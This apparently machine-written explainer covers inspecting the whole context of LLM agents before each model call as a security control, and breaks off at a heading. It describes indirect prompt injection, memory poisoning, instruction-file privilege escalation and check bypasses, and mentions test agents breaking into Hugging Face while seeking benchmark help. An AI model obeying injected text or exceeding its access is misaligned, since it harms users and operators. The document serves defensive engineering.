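# Inspecting the full model context as a security control for LLM agents

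## What does the model in an agent read at each call?

An LLM agent is software that uses a large language model (LLM), a program that predicts the next piece of a text, to carry out a task over many steps. Companies run agents that write code, sort email or deal with customers' complaints. The model takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. The code around it, called the harness, collects the model's input, calls the model, and runs the tools the model selects, such as a web search or a database query.

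The assembled context is everything the harness sends to the model in one call. In a plain chat, it is mostly the person's messages and the model's replies. In an agent, it also includes the developer's instructions, tool descriptions, files, web pages, emails and the results of earlier steps, and strangers may have written some of that text.

Full-context inspection is a security control in which a program, the inspector, examines the whole assembled context before every model call for anything that breaks the operator's security policy. This is a pre-call check, and a narrower form examines only what the user typed. An action check examines a tool call after the model proposes it and before the harness carries it out. A policy enforcement point is the place where software allows or blocks a request according to policy. Whether a pre-call check can serve as one depends on how it connects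 to the harness.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Other agents follow much the same steps:

1. The harness assembles a context from the user's request and whatever other material its code selects.
2. It sends the context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a proposed tool call. A tool call is only a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments.
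3. The harness runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the context, and sends the longer context to the model.

The loop ends when the model answers without proposing another call. In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to readers. The model first responds with a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, and the second context is the whole first context followed by the model's reasoning, the command and the text of the file. After one sentence from the user, the context already includes a document that the user may not have opened in months.

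Codex resends the entire history with each request, so the context grows at every step, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back. Each model has a context window, the largest number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that one call can hold, counting both input and output. When a conversation nears this limit, the harness shortens or summarises the older part, a step called compaction. This can remove a rule that someone stated early on.

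The harness therefore chooses what the model reads, and that choice alone can determine whether the agent succeeds. indepth.dev, a site for software developers, gave one model the same small bug-fixing task under several context strategies. When the harness cut every tool result to its first 500 characters, the agent failed in all three runs. When it shortened only the older results and kept the three newest whole, the agent succeeded in all three. Three runs on one task are weak evidence about which strategy is best in general. The harness stored every tool result in full but sent the model a shortened view. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls that view the "decision state" and also distinguishes it from the raw history.

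### The parts of a context and their authors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history among the things an agent's engineers have to manage, and each of these has its own author.

| Part of the context | Who writes it | Usual message role |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The agent's developer; the model provider may add its own | System or developer |
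| Tool definitions (name, purpose, arguments) | The developer, or an outside company whose tool the agent uses | A separate field, ahead of the messages |
| Memory and project files | The user, colleagues, or the agent itself in an earlier session | User or system, depending on the harness |
| Details of the environment, such as the current folder and date | The harness, sometimes copying names and notes that others wrote | User or system, depending on the harness |
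| The request | The user | User |
| Earlier answers and proposed tool calls | The model | Assistant |
| Tool results, including web pages, emails and retrieved documents | Whoever wrote the page, email or record | Tool |
| Summary of older steps | Usually a model | Depends on the harness |

Codex users need not see most of what the model reads. According to Bolin, before the harness adds the user's first message, it inserts a message describing which folders the agent may change, any extra instructions from a settings file, instructions gathered from several other files, and a note giving the working folder and command shell. Two of these items have the user role, although nobody typed them for that conversation. OpenAI's server then arranges all of this and adds its own system message, whose contents the developer may not know.

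Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, listed the sources of text that the model reads in 12 widely used harnesses, including Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. They used an automated tool to trace each place from which the code loads text, then ran the agents to confirm that text from those places reached the model. They confirmed 282 sources, between 15 and 41 for each agent. Configuration files made up 34.4% of them, add-ons such as outside tools and "skills" (short instruction files for a particular kind of job) 28.0%, memory and instruction files 24.1%, and details of the environment 13.5%.

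For those percentages, the researchers counted each source once, whether it was a one-line setting or a tool that returns whole documents. They left out sources that could not carry free-form text because they were studying attacks. The inventory is therefore better evidence of how many sources feed into a context than of what fills it. Li and colleagues also found that vendors often do not disclose these sources clearly, so a company running one of these agents may not know which files the harness loads, or when.

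### Message roles

With so many authors in one context, the model needs some indication of whose instructions come first. Providers supply it by giving each message a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave, defines five:

- **System:** messages that OpenAI adds.
- **Developer:** messages from whoever built the application.
- **User:** input from the person using it, and also a catch-all for other data that an application wants to supply.
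- **Assistant:** the model's own output.
- **Tool:** the output of a program, such as a search or a database query.

When instructions conflict, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority by default. If a web page contains the sentence "send this file to the following address", the model should treat the sentence as information about the page and act on it only if someone with authority has asked the model to follow the page's instructions.

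Other providers use different formats. Anthropic's interface has a system field that comes before every message, and it also accepts system messages later in a conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that the model should treat these as coming from the operator of the application, and that they take precedence over what the end user asks. Tool results appear in marked blocks inside messages with the user role. Google's interface also places tool results in user content and keeps the standing instructions in a separate field. A message labeled "user" can therefore contain a customer's question or the output of a database.

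The harness assigns each text its role, and the assignment varies between harnesses. Li and colleagues found that project instruction files enter in the user role in Codex and Claude Code, but in the system role in six other agents, including Cline and OpenClaw. Of the 282 sources they confirmed, 183 (64.9%) entered in the system role and 30 (10.6%) in the tool role. Most of the routes by which outside text could enter therefore led to the role with the highest authority. OpenAI's interface also lets a developer send "assistant" messages that the model never produced, so a text's role may have little to do with who wrote it.

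### One sequence of tokens

Before the model processes a context, software turns all of it, including the boundaries between messages, into a single sequence of tokens, each represented by a number. The model then calculates which token is likely to come next, given everything before it.

A program that queries a database in SQL can send the command and the data separately, and the database engine then never runs the data as a command, whatever it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that an LLM does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. For that reason, the NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

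Any separation between roles comes from training. Providers train their models on many conversations in which the right response follows the higher role and disregards orders in tool results. The models learn to do the same, but incompletely. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect the spec, partly because no training process can cover every situation and partly because a model may generalise from its training in unintended ways.

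*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) proposes an explanation for how the separation fails. The experiments measured how strongly a model's internal representation of each token marked it as the model's own reasoning. Real reasoning scored 85% on average, while text from users scored 3% and text from the assistant's answers scored 5%. The reasoning text still scored 83% without the markers that normally set it apart, and 85% with markers identifying it as a user's message. The model assigned roles based far more on writing style than on labels. Tests on several models also found that style determined the role when a command written like a user's message was hidden in a tool's output, the case that concerns agents most. Attackers can exploit this because they control the style of the text they inject, even though the provider controls the labels.

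Models can also make the opposite mistake and distrust genuine instructions. Anthropic warns developers that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may ignore a genuine system message if it comes directly after a tool result, because their training to resist planted instructions can lead them to treat it as untrusted text. A database would make neither mistake, because it does not separate commands from data by judging the text.

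### Prompt injection and the two error rates

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* distinguishes direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the user is the attacker and types the instructions. In indirect injection, the user is honest, and the attacker's instructions are in something the agent reads on the user's behalf, such as an email, a web page or a tool result.

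Matsuzaki demonstrates the indirect kind of attack in *Securing AI agents*, written for Datadog, a company that sells monitoring and security software. A user innocently asks an agent to read and summarise an issue, which is a problem report on the code-hosting site GitHub. The issue contains an instruction to call a second tool, which returns a secret credential, and to put the result in the reply. Matsuzaki left the protective software in place but turned off blocking so that the attack could finish. The agent fetched the dummy credential and included it in its answer.

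The same words can be a direct or an indirect injection, depending on the harness. A customer who types a manipulative complaint into a company's support chat is attempting direct injection. If the customer emails the complaint instead and an employee asks the agent to deal with it, the agent reads it through a tool, so the attempt is indirect.

An inspector that looks for injections has a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items it flags, and a false-negative rate, which is the share of harmful items it lets through. If it flags 20 of 1,000 harmless contexts and misses 15 of 100 that contain an injection, its false-positive rate is 2% and its false-negative rate is 15%. The two rates have different denominators, so a single "accuracy" figure can hide either one. Two inspectors' rates are comparable only if both judge the same kind of item, such as single messages or whole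 tasks.

Most inspectors produce a score, and the operator decides how high it must be to raise an alarm. Datadog's product, for example, has a setting that runs from 0 (most aggressive) to 1 (most lenient). Matsuzaki notes that a more aggressive setting misses fewer attacks but flags more harmless material.

### An example: one support ticket, 50 calls

This example is hypothetical and uses round numbers for easy arithmetic. An online retailer runs a customer-support agent. A customer writes in the support chat that an order arrived damaged and asks for a refund. The message is 200 tokens long, about 150 words. The agent makes 50 model calls before it closes the ticket.

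The first context has 20,000 tokens, mostly the retailer's instructions, which include the rule "refunds above $200 need approval", and the definitions of the agent's tools. Each later call adds 4,000 tokens for the model's latest tool call and its result, perhaps an order record, a delivery firm's email, a seller's product page or the text of a scanned receipt. The retailer's own systems produce some of this material, and people outside the company write the rest. The customer sends no further messages and the harness never compacts the context, so at call *n* the model reads 20,000 + 4,000 × (*n* − 1) tokens.

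| | First call | 50th call |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (with the refund rule) and tool definitions | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Customer's account details and help articles | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Customer's message | 200 | 200 |
| Tool calls and results added since the first call | 0 | 196,000 |
| Total tokens | 20,000 | 216,000 |
| Customer's message as a share of the total | 1% | 0.09% |

By the sixth call, the customer's words have fallen to 0.5% of the context. If the customer sent ten more messages of the same length, replacing some of the tool text, their words would still make up only about 1% of the last context.

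## What does a check on the user's message miss?

In the support-ticket example, a check on the customer's message alone would leave 99.9% of what the model reads at the last call unexamined.

The AI module for Drupal, a system for building websites, has two guardrails, which are automatic checks on a model's input or output. One searches for text patterns, and the other keeps the conversation to permitted topics. Both receive the whole conversation, but abhisekmazumdar reported in *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message* that they examine only its final message. In the report's example, a user breaks a rule in one message and then sends an innocent follow-up, which the guardrail allows without checking the earlier message. The example is a little weak because a guardrail that ran on the first message should have blocked it. The gap matters more when the guardrail never checked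 the earlier messages, for instance because the harness loaded them from an old session. Both proposed fixes would check all of the user's messages but nothing else.

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a setting that limits the check to the user's latest message, which can reduce cost and improve performance in long conversations. The setting is off by default. A check that reads the whole history finds the same offending message again at every later call. According to Strands Agents' *Guardrails*, the toolkit overwrites a blocked message in the stored conversation so that the message does not also block the user's next questions.

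agentgateway has a much wider default. It is a gateway, meaning a proxy server through which an organisation sends its model calls, and its check on requests covers the system prompt, the messages and the tool results unless the operator changes the setting.

There are four separate arguments for reading more than the user's message, and some of them do not require an inspector to see the whole context at once.

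### Hostile text arrives by other routes

An attacker can influence an agent without messaging it directly. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an indirect injection may succeed even when the user has typed nothing. For example, an agent that sorts incoming mail on a timer may have no user message to check.

Li and colleagues found 282 sources of text in 12 harnesses and studied what happens when text moves from one source to another. They describe each source by its content, its message role and its scope, which is whether the harness uses the text in one session, in one project, or in everything the user does on that computer. Of the 282 sources, 27 last for a single session, 181 belong to a project and 74 belong to the user, so about nine in ten can affect later sessions.

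The study describes two kinds of privilege escalation, which means gaining more authority than one was given. In the first, text moves to a source with a higher role. For example, a sentence in a tool result can cause the agent to copy it into an instruction file, which the harness then presents to the model as a message from the user or the developer. In the second, text moves to a source with a wider scope, so something the agent read during one task returns in the next task or in a different project. A single move can give text both a higher role and a wider scope.

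To test this, the researchers listed every pair of sources where moving text from one to the other could raise its role or scope. Of the 1,761 pairs, 940 raised only the role, 640 only the scope, and 181 both. For each pair, an automated tool planted a harmless instruction in the lower source and ran the agent. It then deleted the original instruction and ran the agent again on an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the instruction reached the higher source in 1,315 pairs (75%), and the agent obeyed it in 1,034 (59%). At least some of these moves worked in each of the 12 harnesses.

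In the second run, the user's message is harmless, and the web page or tool result that caused the problem is gone. A check on the user's message would find nothing wrong in either run.

Li and colleagues call all 282 sources vulnerable in their introduction, but they counted any source that carried test text to the model. The tests on pairs are the better evidence that an outsider's text can spread. These tests used one simple template for the planted instruction, so a skilled attacker might do better.

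Li and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors or maintainers of all 12 harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, and new versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline are meant to reduce the risk. The researchers also want each vendor to publish a "context manifest", a list of everything its harness loads, with each item's role and scope, much as some software companies list the components in their products.

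Memory is one of the routes with the widest scope. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text placed in ordinary documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, could make an assistant store a false memory about its user. The tests covered six models that were current in May 2026. When the model wrote its own memories, GPT-5.5 stored false preferences and beliefs in 99.8% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. Claude stored false memories about actions the agent should take in only 6.5% of trials.

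The researchers then opened new conversations without the document. When the new conversation was on a related subject, the memory system retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time. Once it was in the context, the models acted on it in 42% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of memory. On unrelated subjects, the system seldom retrieved the memory, and it had little effect. The researchers also took some of the attacks that had worked and tried them on the public versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi stored it in 22 of 25.

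Companies already use this technique for marketing. Microsoft (2026) described web pages whose "Summarize with AI" buttons contain hidden instructions for the reader's assistant, such as remembering the company as a trusted source. It counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The button puts the instruction into the link that opens the assistant, so it arrives as part of the user's message. A check on that message could catch the instruction then, but in later sessions it would miss the stored memory, which is all that remains.

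Prompt injections also appear on ordinary web pages, though most are crude. In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Google searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the matches by intent, and reviewed the results by hand. Most matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. The genuine attempts included pranks and efforts to make assistants recommend a business or to keep AI agents away from a site. A small number tried, without much skill, to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts behind that percentage, and the archive leaves out most social media.

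In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the archive's October 2025 collection for 3,963 known phrases. After validating the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. In the archive, site operators had placed four fifths of the injections, and more than half of these were in headers, the technical information that a web server sends with a page.

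In 5,200 trials, the same researchers asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections. Compliance with the injections was highest, at 8%, among smaller models reading plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

These rates are far below those of Li and colleagues and Pulipaka and colleagues, who designed their attacks to succeed, whereas many of the web injections were jokes or notices to bots. Both web searches also relied on familiar phrases, so they would have missed more carefully worded injections. And someone who wants to fool one retailer's refund agent is more likely to email that retailer than to publish a web page and wait for the agent to read it.

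A weak point of this argument is that it supports checking every route into the context, but not rereading the whole context before each call. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* lists users' messages, tool outputs, messages from other agents, retrieved content and memory as places where hostile text can get in. It calls checking only direct user input an "anti-pattern", a common mistake, and rates the resulting risk as high. But its remedy is to check each piece before it enters the context. The sample code in AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* checks each new piece once. One function checks the user's newest message, a second checks the arguments of each tool call, and a third checks each tool result when it comes back.

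Checking text as it enters the context works only if the operator knows every source it can come from. Li and colleagues spent 40 hours listing the sources in two harnesses by hand. Their automated tool, which had the full source code, found 28 of the 30 sources in Codex and 38 of the 42 in Gemini CLI. Some harnesses also collect file names or notes on recent code changes automatically, and this text never passes through a tool whose results the operator could check.

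An inspector placed just before the model call reads all of this text, whatever route it took, but only in the place where the harness put it. An attacker's sentence that has ended up in an instruction file looks like a legitimate instruction unless the harness has attached a provenance label, which records where the text came from. A false memory is even harder to spot because it may be a single line about the brand of drink the user prefers.

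### Pieces that are harmless alone

A check on the user's message can miss attacks that have no single hostile passage. Parloa's *Inside Conversation Defense* describes a test of an agent that handles debt collection and payments. Some testers, posing as callers, put fake agent replies into their messages to claim that the agent had already verified their identity. Others claimed partway through the conversation to be supervisors. Neither kind of message would have looked harmful on its own. The inspector could detect the fraud only by comparing the claim with the earlier conversation, in which no verification had taken place.

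Check Point, a security company, gives the example of a support agent that looks up a customer's record and sends an email. The agent's decision may depend on an old system prompt, the user's request, an incoming ticket, a company policy, a stored memory and the output of an earlier tool. Each could be legitimate, but together they could still lead to the wrong email.

Harmful combinations can also build up without an attacker. Check Point discusses the 2026 incident in which agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for information that would help them solve a benchmark. Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 of the agents' actions. Most attempts led nowhere, but each result narrowed the search or revealed something else to try. The agents were guided largely by the output of their own tools.

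The company's answer is a "chain of custody" for context, a term borrowed from the handling of evidence in court. For each piece of context, the operator should be able to answer six questions:

- Where did it come from?
- How far does the organisation trust that source?
- Why is it here?
- Is it still current?
- Does it contain anything sensitive?
- Which decision did it influence?

A provenance label could record the answers to most of these questions, and an inspector could use them before the model call. The last question can't be answered until the model has responded, so its answer is more useful to an investigator than to a pre-call check.

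There is less evidence for this second argument than for the first. Parloa and Check Point both sell products that inspect conversations, and neither reports how often such combinations occur or how often its product catches them. No exact rule identifies a bad combination, so the inspector has to follow the conversation about as well as the agent does, and detectors already make mistakes on single passages.

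It may also be easier to judge a combination after the model has replied, when the inspector can see what the agent is about to do. Lakera, which sells a screening service, checks proposed tool calls and requires customers to send the conversation history so that it can compare each call with the user's request. Datadog says that code that receives only the current call's arguments cannot tell whether the call is dangerous given the conversation so far. The inspector needs the history in both cases, but Datadog's argument does not settle whether the inspector should read it before or after the model call.

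### A needed rule can be absent

Suppose the retailer's harness compacts its context at the 40th call. The summary records that the customer wants a refund for a damaged order but omits the rule that refunds above $200 need approval. Everything that arrives afterwards is harmless. The model approves a $450 refund because nothing in its context forbids it.

A scan for hostile text cannot catch this, however many sources it covers, because there is no hostile text. Someone can also cause it on purpose. Li and colleagues found that several harnesses rank competing instruction files and load only the highest-ranked one. An outsider who can add a file to a project, for example by proposing a code change, may be able to replace the project's own rules with others. In one harness, an empty folder, which has no text to scan, stopped a whole set of skills from loading when it was in the right place.

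This argument depends on the assembled context more than the other three do, because you can't tell what is missing until the context is complete. An inspector can then compare it with a list of required texts and stop the call if one is absent. The operator has to write that list and keep it up to date, because the inspector can't detect that a rule is missing unless the rule is on the list. Even when a rule is in the context, the model may not follow it.

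Many rules are simpler to enforce in the tools. If the refund tool rejects any amount above $200 without an approval code, the limit holds whether or not the model has read the rule. Checking for missing rules is therefore most useful for rules about what the agent writes, such as a ban on discussing one customer's orders with another, because the model's answer reaches the customer without passing through a tool.

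### The model call itself sends data out

Unless an organisation runs the model on its own machines, every model call sends the assembled context to an outside company. Suppose the support agent's third call leads it to fetch an order record that mistakenly contains a full payment card number. The harness adds the record to the context, and the fourth call sends the number to the model provider. A check on the customer's message would have found nothing wrong, and an action check would have found only a routine order lookup. Because the harness resends the whole history with each call, the provider has received the number 47 times by the 50th call.

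Data can also leave before the agent uses a tool. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline add the names of files in the working folder to the context. The version of Claude Code that Li and colleagues tested ran several commands at startup and added the user's name, a list of changed files and the five most recent commit messages. A folder name that mentions a client or an unannounced product would go to the provider with the first request, even if the user had typed only "hello".

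Some products check more than the user's message. In Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence*, the software masks personal information before the model call to prevent leaks to outside processing. A separate check then looks for injections in new tool results.

This argument matters more if the organisation treats its model provider as an outsider. Many companies have contracts that let the provider process customer data, and an agent may need a customer's address to send a replacement. But the agent has no use for a card number. Masking the number when the order record arrives would protect it as well as checking the whole context would, but it would not cover the names and notes that the harness collects by itself.

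An inspector meant to keep data inside a company can also send it out. The sample code from AWS sends each piece of text to an AWS service for judgement. This adds no new recipient for a company that already uses models hosted by AWS, but a company whose model runs elsewhere would send its data to a second outside company.

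## What makes a check before the model call an enforcement point?

To enforce a policy, an inspector has to finish its check before the model call goes out, and the result has to determine whether the call is sent. An inspector that reads every context but only writes to a log can't stop a leak. In the support-ticket example, if the fourth call sends a card number to the model provider, the log records the leak after it has happened.

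*Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from NIST, the US standards agency, describes systems that don't grant a request access merely because it comes from inside the organisation's network. It divides access control between two components. The policy decision point "computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies". The policy enforcement point then allows, monitors or ends the connection between the requester and the resource. One program can do both jobs.

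In the retailer's agent, the enforcement point is the code that either sends the context to the provider or holds it back. The decision point is what that code uses to decide, such as a list of patterns, a set of rules or a second model. Either can fail while the other works. If a detector misses 15 injections in 100, the enforcement code will let those through even when it works correctly. Injections can also get through in calls that never reach the detector, however accurate it is.

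NIST illustrates the limits of an enforcement point with an airport. Passengers pass a security checkpoint, and the airport then treats everyone in the boarding area as trusted. The checkpoint can't apply rules to anything that happens beyond it. Similarly, once the model has the context, a pre-call check can't affect the answer the model writes or the tool call it proposes. It can enforce rules about what the model reads and what the provider receives, but rules about what the agent then does need an action check.

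### Four conditions

Computer security has had a strict standard for enforcement points since the early 1970s, when people with different clearances began to share one military computer. The standard is the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The second requirement matches complete mediation, a 1975 design principle that the system must check every access to every object. Under this principle, designers should also be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses an earlier answer, because permissions may have changed since.

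A check before the model call must run every time and resist tampering, as a classic reference monitor must. It must also inspect the exact text sent to the model and be able to stop the call. A classic monitor checked a program's reference to the same piece of memory the program then used. An agent's context passes through several programs on its way to the model, so the inspected text may differ from the text sent. The classic monitor also sat in the only path to the data, so a refusal stopped the program. A guardrail can run in parallel with the model call and refuse too late to stop it.

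A pre-call check is therefore an enforcement point if it meets four conditions:

1. Every model call passes through it.
2. It reads exactly what the model will read.
3. It can stop or change the call.
4. An attacker cannot alter it.

The requirement that the mechanism be completely testable is harder to meet. A reviewer can thoroughly test a rule that finds card numbers because it fits on one page of code, but nobody can test a detector that is itself a language model as thoroughly. The operator can still keep the enforcement code small and have it call a large detector that sometimes errs.

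An operator can put the check in a hook (a point where the harness runs the developer's own code), in a gateway, or at the model provider.

### Every model call passes through the check

Some agent framework features with names like "input guardrail" run only once per task. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, runs input guardrails on the initial user input, and only for the first agent in a workflow. If the retailer's first agent passes the ticket to a second agent that handles refunds, the second agent's input guardrails never run. The first agent's guardrail checks the customer's 200 tokens once over the 50 calls.

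The same library has a hook that fits the purpose better, `callModelInputFilter`. According to OpenAI's *RunConfig*, this function runs immediately before the model call and can edit the instructions and the input. It receives the combined input, including the session's stored history. Developers set the filter separately for each run, so if another part of the retailer's program starts a run without setting it, that run has no filter.

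LangChain, another agent framework, calls its add-on code middleware. A middleware function named `wrapModelCall` runs around each model call and can skip it, make it once or repeat it. According to LangChain's *WrapModelCallHook*, the function can also change the system prompt and add or remove tools.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has a callback that runs before each model call. According to ADK's *Callbacks*, it can edit the request, or skip the call by returning a reply in the model's place. ADK recommends plugins for security guardrails. Unlike a callback, which belongs to one agent, a plugin applies to every agent in the same runner, the component that executes them.

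A hook that runs before the model call can still read too little, as Google's sample callbacks show. The Python and TypeScript samples look for a forbidden word only in the first part of the latest message, while the Go sample searches all the messages. A developer who copies the Python sample gets a check that runs 50 times per ticket and never rereads the earlier history.

Pi, an extensible coding agent, has one hook for the messages before each model call and another for the finished request. The second is a provider hook, which Pi runs only when the connection to that provider exposes the relevant stage. An operator who relies on it has to test it with every provider the agent uses.

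| Framework | Hook before each model call | What the hook can do | Narrower feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `callModelInputFilter`, if the run sets it | Edit the instructions and input | Input guardrails read the first user input, for the first agent only |
| LangChain | `wrapModelCall` | Edit the request or skip the call | `beforeAgent` runs once, before the loop starts |
| Google's ADK | `before_model_callback`, on an agent or in a plugin | Edit the request or answer in the model's place | Python and TypeScript samples read only the latest message |
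| Pi | `context`, and `before_provider_request` where the connection supports it | Replace the messages or the whole request | `input` handles only what the user sends |

An agent also makes model calls outside its main loop. A harness may use a model to summarise old steps, and a tool may call a model itself. The guardrail can be another such call. In OpenAI's sample, a second agent decides whether the user is asking for help with maths homework.

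A gateway can cover all of these calls, whichever framework makes them, because it works on traffic, not code, but only if there is no other route to the model. In one of NIST's designs, the resource communicates only with the gateway in front of it. A retailer can't make a public model provider do that, but it can get nearly the same effect by storing the provider's access keys only on the gateway and blocking direct connections from its network. An employee who runs a coding agent on a personal account from home will still bypass the gateway.

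### The check reads exactly what the model will read

The order in which hooks run affects what an inspector can check. LangChain's wrapping functions nest, with the first in the list outermost, and LangChain advises developers to put critical middleware first. An inspector placed first reads the request before the other functions change it. If the next function adds retrieved documents to the system prompt, they reach the model without being inspected. An inspector at the end of the list checks the final version, and does so again on every retry.

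ADK has the same problem because it runs plugins before an agent's own callbacks. A plugin covers every agent, but an agent's callback can edit the request after the plugin has approved it. An operator could use a plugin to cover every agent and also check the final request at a gateway.

Even the last program on the customer's side may not receive the full context. OpenAI can store the conversation on its own servers, so that the harness sends only the new part and an identifier for the rest. According to *Running agents*, a guide to the Python version of OpenAI's SDK, the input filter may then receive only the new part. At the 50th call of the support ticket, that is at most 4,000 of the 216,000 tokens, or less than 2%, not counting any standing instructions the harness sends again. The same limit applies to a gateway.

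An inspector that has checked every earlier piece could rebuild the context from its own copies. But OpenAI's stored conversations are meant to be shared between programs, so a program the inspector doesn't monitor may have added text. The inspector would have no record of that text and no way to detect that it was missing. OpenAI also offers sessions whose storage the application controls, and an operator who wants to inspect whole contexts should choose those.

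OpenAI can also host the whole agent. It keeps the agent's configuration, conversation and saved work in a session, and the customer's program sends a message and follows the events as they arrive. The program can retrieve the saved messages and tool calls and cancel work in progress, but it can't intercept the calls that OpenAI's loop makes to the model. When the agent needs a function in the customer's own code, the customer can still inspect the result before returning it, because the session waits for that result.

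Several other things may be unreadable to an inspector on the customer's side:

- Encrypted items. When one agent gives a task to another, OpenAI allows the task to travel as encrypted content. Bolin's description of Codex includes encrypted records of the model's earlier reasoning, which only OpenAI's servers can decrypt.
- Compacted history. OpenAI's compaction service, which Codex uses, returns an encrypted item that stands for the older conversation. Microsoft offers a compaction service too, which Microsoft Azure's *Compact a conversation* recommends for long-running work. If the summary is encrypted, an inspector can't tell whether the rule about refunds above $200 survived.
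- Results of hosted tools. The provider can run a web search on its own servers while it is answering a call. The results then reach the model after the pre-call check has finished. OpenAI's guardrails for tools don't cover these hosted tools either.
- Images. OpenAI's *Input Items* includes a field for a file identifier, so a request can refer to a customer's photograph without containing it. The inspector has to fetch the file and then interpret the picture, including any writing in it.

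Tool definitions can also be easy to overlook. According to *Run Config*, the filter in the Python SDK can edit only the input and the instructions. The filter also receives the agent, so its code could look up the tools there, but a developer has to think of doing so. And since OpenAI adds its own system message on its servers, no check on the customer's side can inspect the complete context of an OpenAI model.

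NIST describes the same difficulty with encrypted network traffic, which an organisation often can't decrypt. It suggests using metadata, such as the traffic's source and destination. An inspector could record the type and size of an encrypted item and which earlier call produced it. Those facts can show that an item came from somewhere unexpected, but not what the model will read in it.

The operator therefore needs an explicit rule for unreadable parts. A strict rule would stop any call that contains an unreadable part. A looser rule might accept encrypted reasoning that the same provider returned earlier in the same task, but reject an image that the inspector can't fetch. Without a rule, the inspector will probably approve the readable parts, and the log will record an approval for the whole context.

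### The check can stop or change the call

By default, the OpenAI Agents SDK starts its input guardrails at the same time as the model, which saves time. If a guardrail rejects the input, the model may already have used tokens or run tools. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends the blocking mode, in which the model waits for the guardrails to finish, when the cost or risk of starting the main agent is too high. Only the blocking mode can stop the model from reading input that a guardrail rejects, but it adds the guardrails' running time to the call.

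Stopping is not the only useful response. Pydantic, whose framework also has guardrails, allows them to approve a value, replace it, block it or ask for another attempt. When several guards run in a chain and one replaces the text, the next guard inspects the replacement, so Pydantic advises putting the guard that removes secrets first. For a whole context, six verdicts cover most cases, here with examples from the support ticket:

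- Allow: the code sends the context unchanged.
- Redact: the code replaces the card number in the order record with a placeholder and sends the rest.
- Annotate: the code marks a seller's product page as outside text that has no authority to give instructions.
- Quarantine: the code removes the product page, keeps it for a reviewer and leaves a short note in its place.
- Ask a person: the code holds the call until an employee approves or rejects it.
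- Block: the code refuses to make the call and passes the ticket to an employee.

Annotation is the weakest response to a suspected injection because the model still reads the text and may follow it despite the mark, as the role-confusion experiments suggest. Quarantine removes the text completely, but the agent may then lack a fact it needs, such as the seller's return period, and may guess.

The pseudocode below puts the verdicts together. `decide` is the policy decision point, and the rest is the enforcement point.

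```
function checked_call(request):
    repeat up to 3 times:
        try:
            verdict = decide(request, policy, time_limit)
        on timeout or inspector error:
            write the failure to the log
            verdict = FAILURE_VERDICT     # block or allow

        if verdict is allow:
            return send_to_provider(request)

        if verdict is block:
            return stop_task("policy")

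        if verdict is ask_a_person:
            if person_approves(request):
                return send_to_provider(request)
            return stop_task("rejected")

        # the verdict is redact, annotate or quarantine
        request = edit(request, verdict)

    return stop_task("no acceptable version")
```

The function sends the same `request` that it inspected, and nothing else can edit it in between. After an edit, the loop inspects the new version, because removing a passage may also remove a required rule. The limit of three attempts prevents endless repetition if the inspector keeps flagging its own edits. The function meets the first condition only if no code other than `send_to_provider` holds the provider's access key.

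A filter's edits may not last. OpenAI's Python SDK gives the filter a copy of the prepared input, so masking the card number at the fourth call leaves the original in the history, and the filter has to mask it again at every later call. If the provider stores the conversation, a number the filter missed once stays on the provider's servers, and masking later input doesn't remove it.

Asking a person raises a similar problem. When a tool call needs approval, OpenAI's SDK pauses the run, returns a state that the application can store, and resumes when someone decides. A developer could build the same pause for model calls. But a passage that the inspector flagged at call 10 is still in the context at call 11, and a simple implementation would ask the employee about it 40 more times, so the inspector has to store the approval. To respect complete mediation, it should tie the approval to a fingerprint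 of the exact passage (a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does) and drop the approval when the policy changes.

### When the check gives no answer

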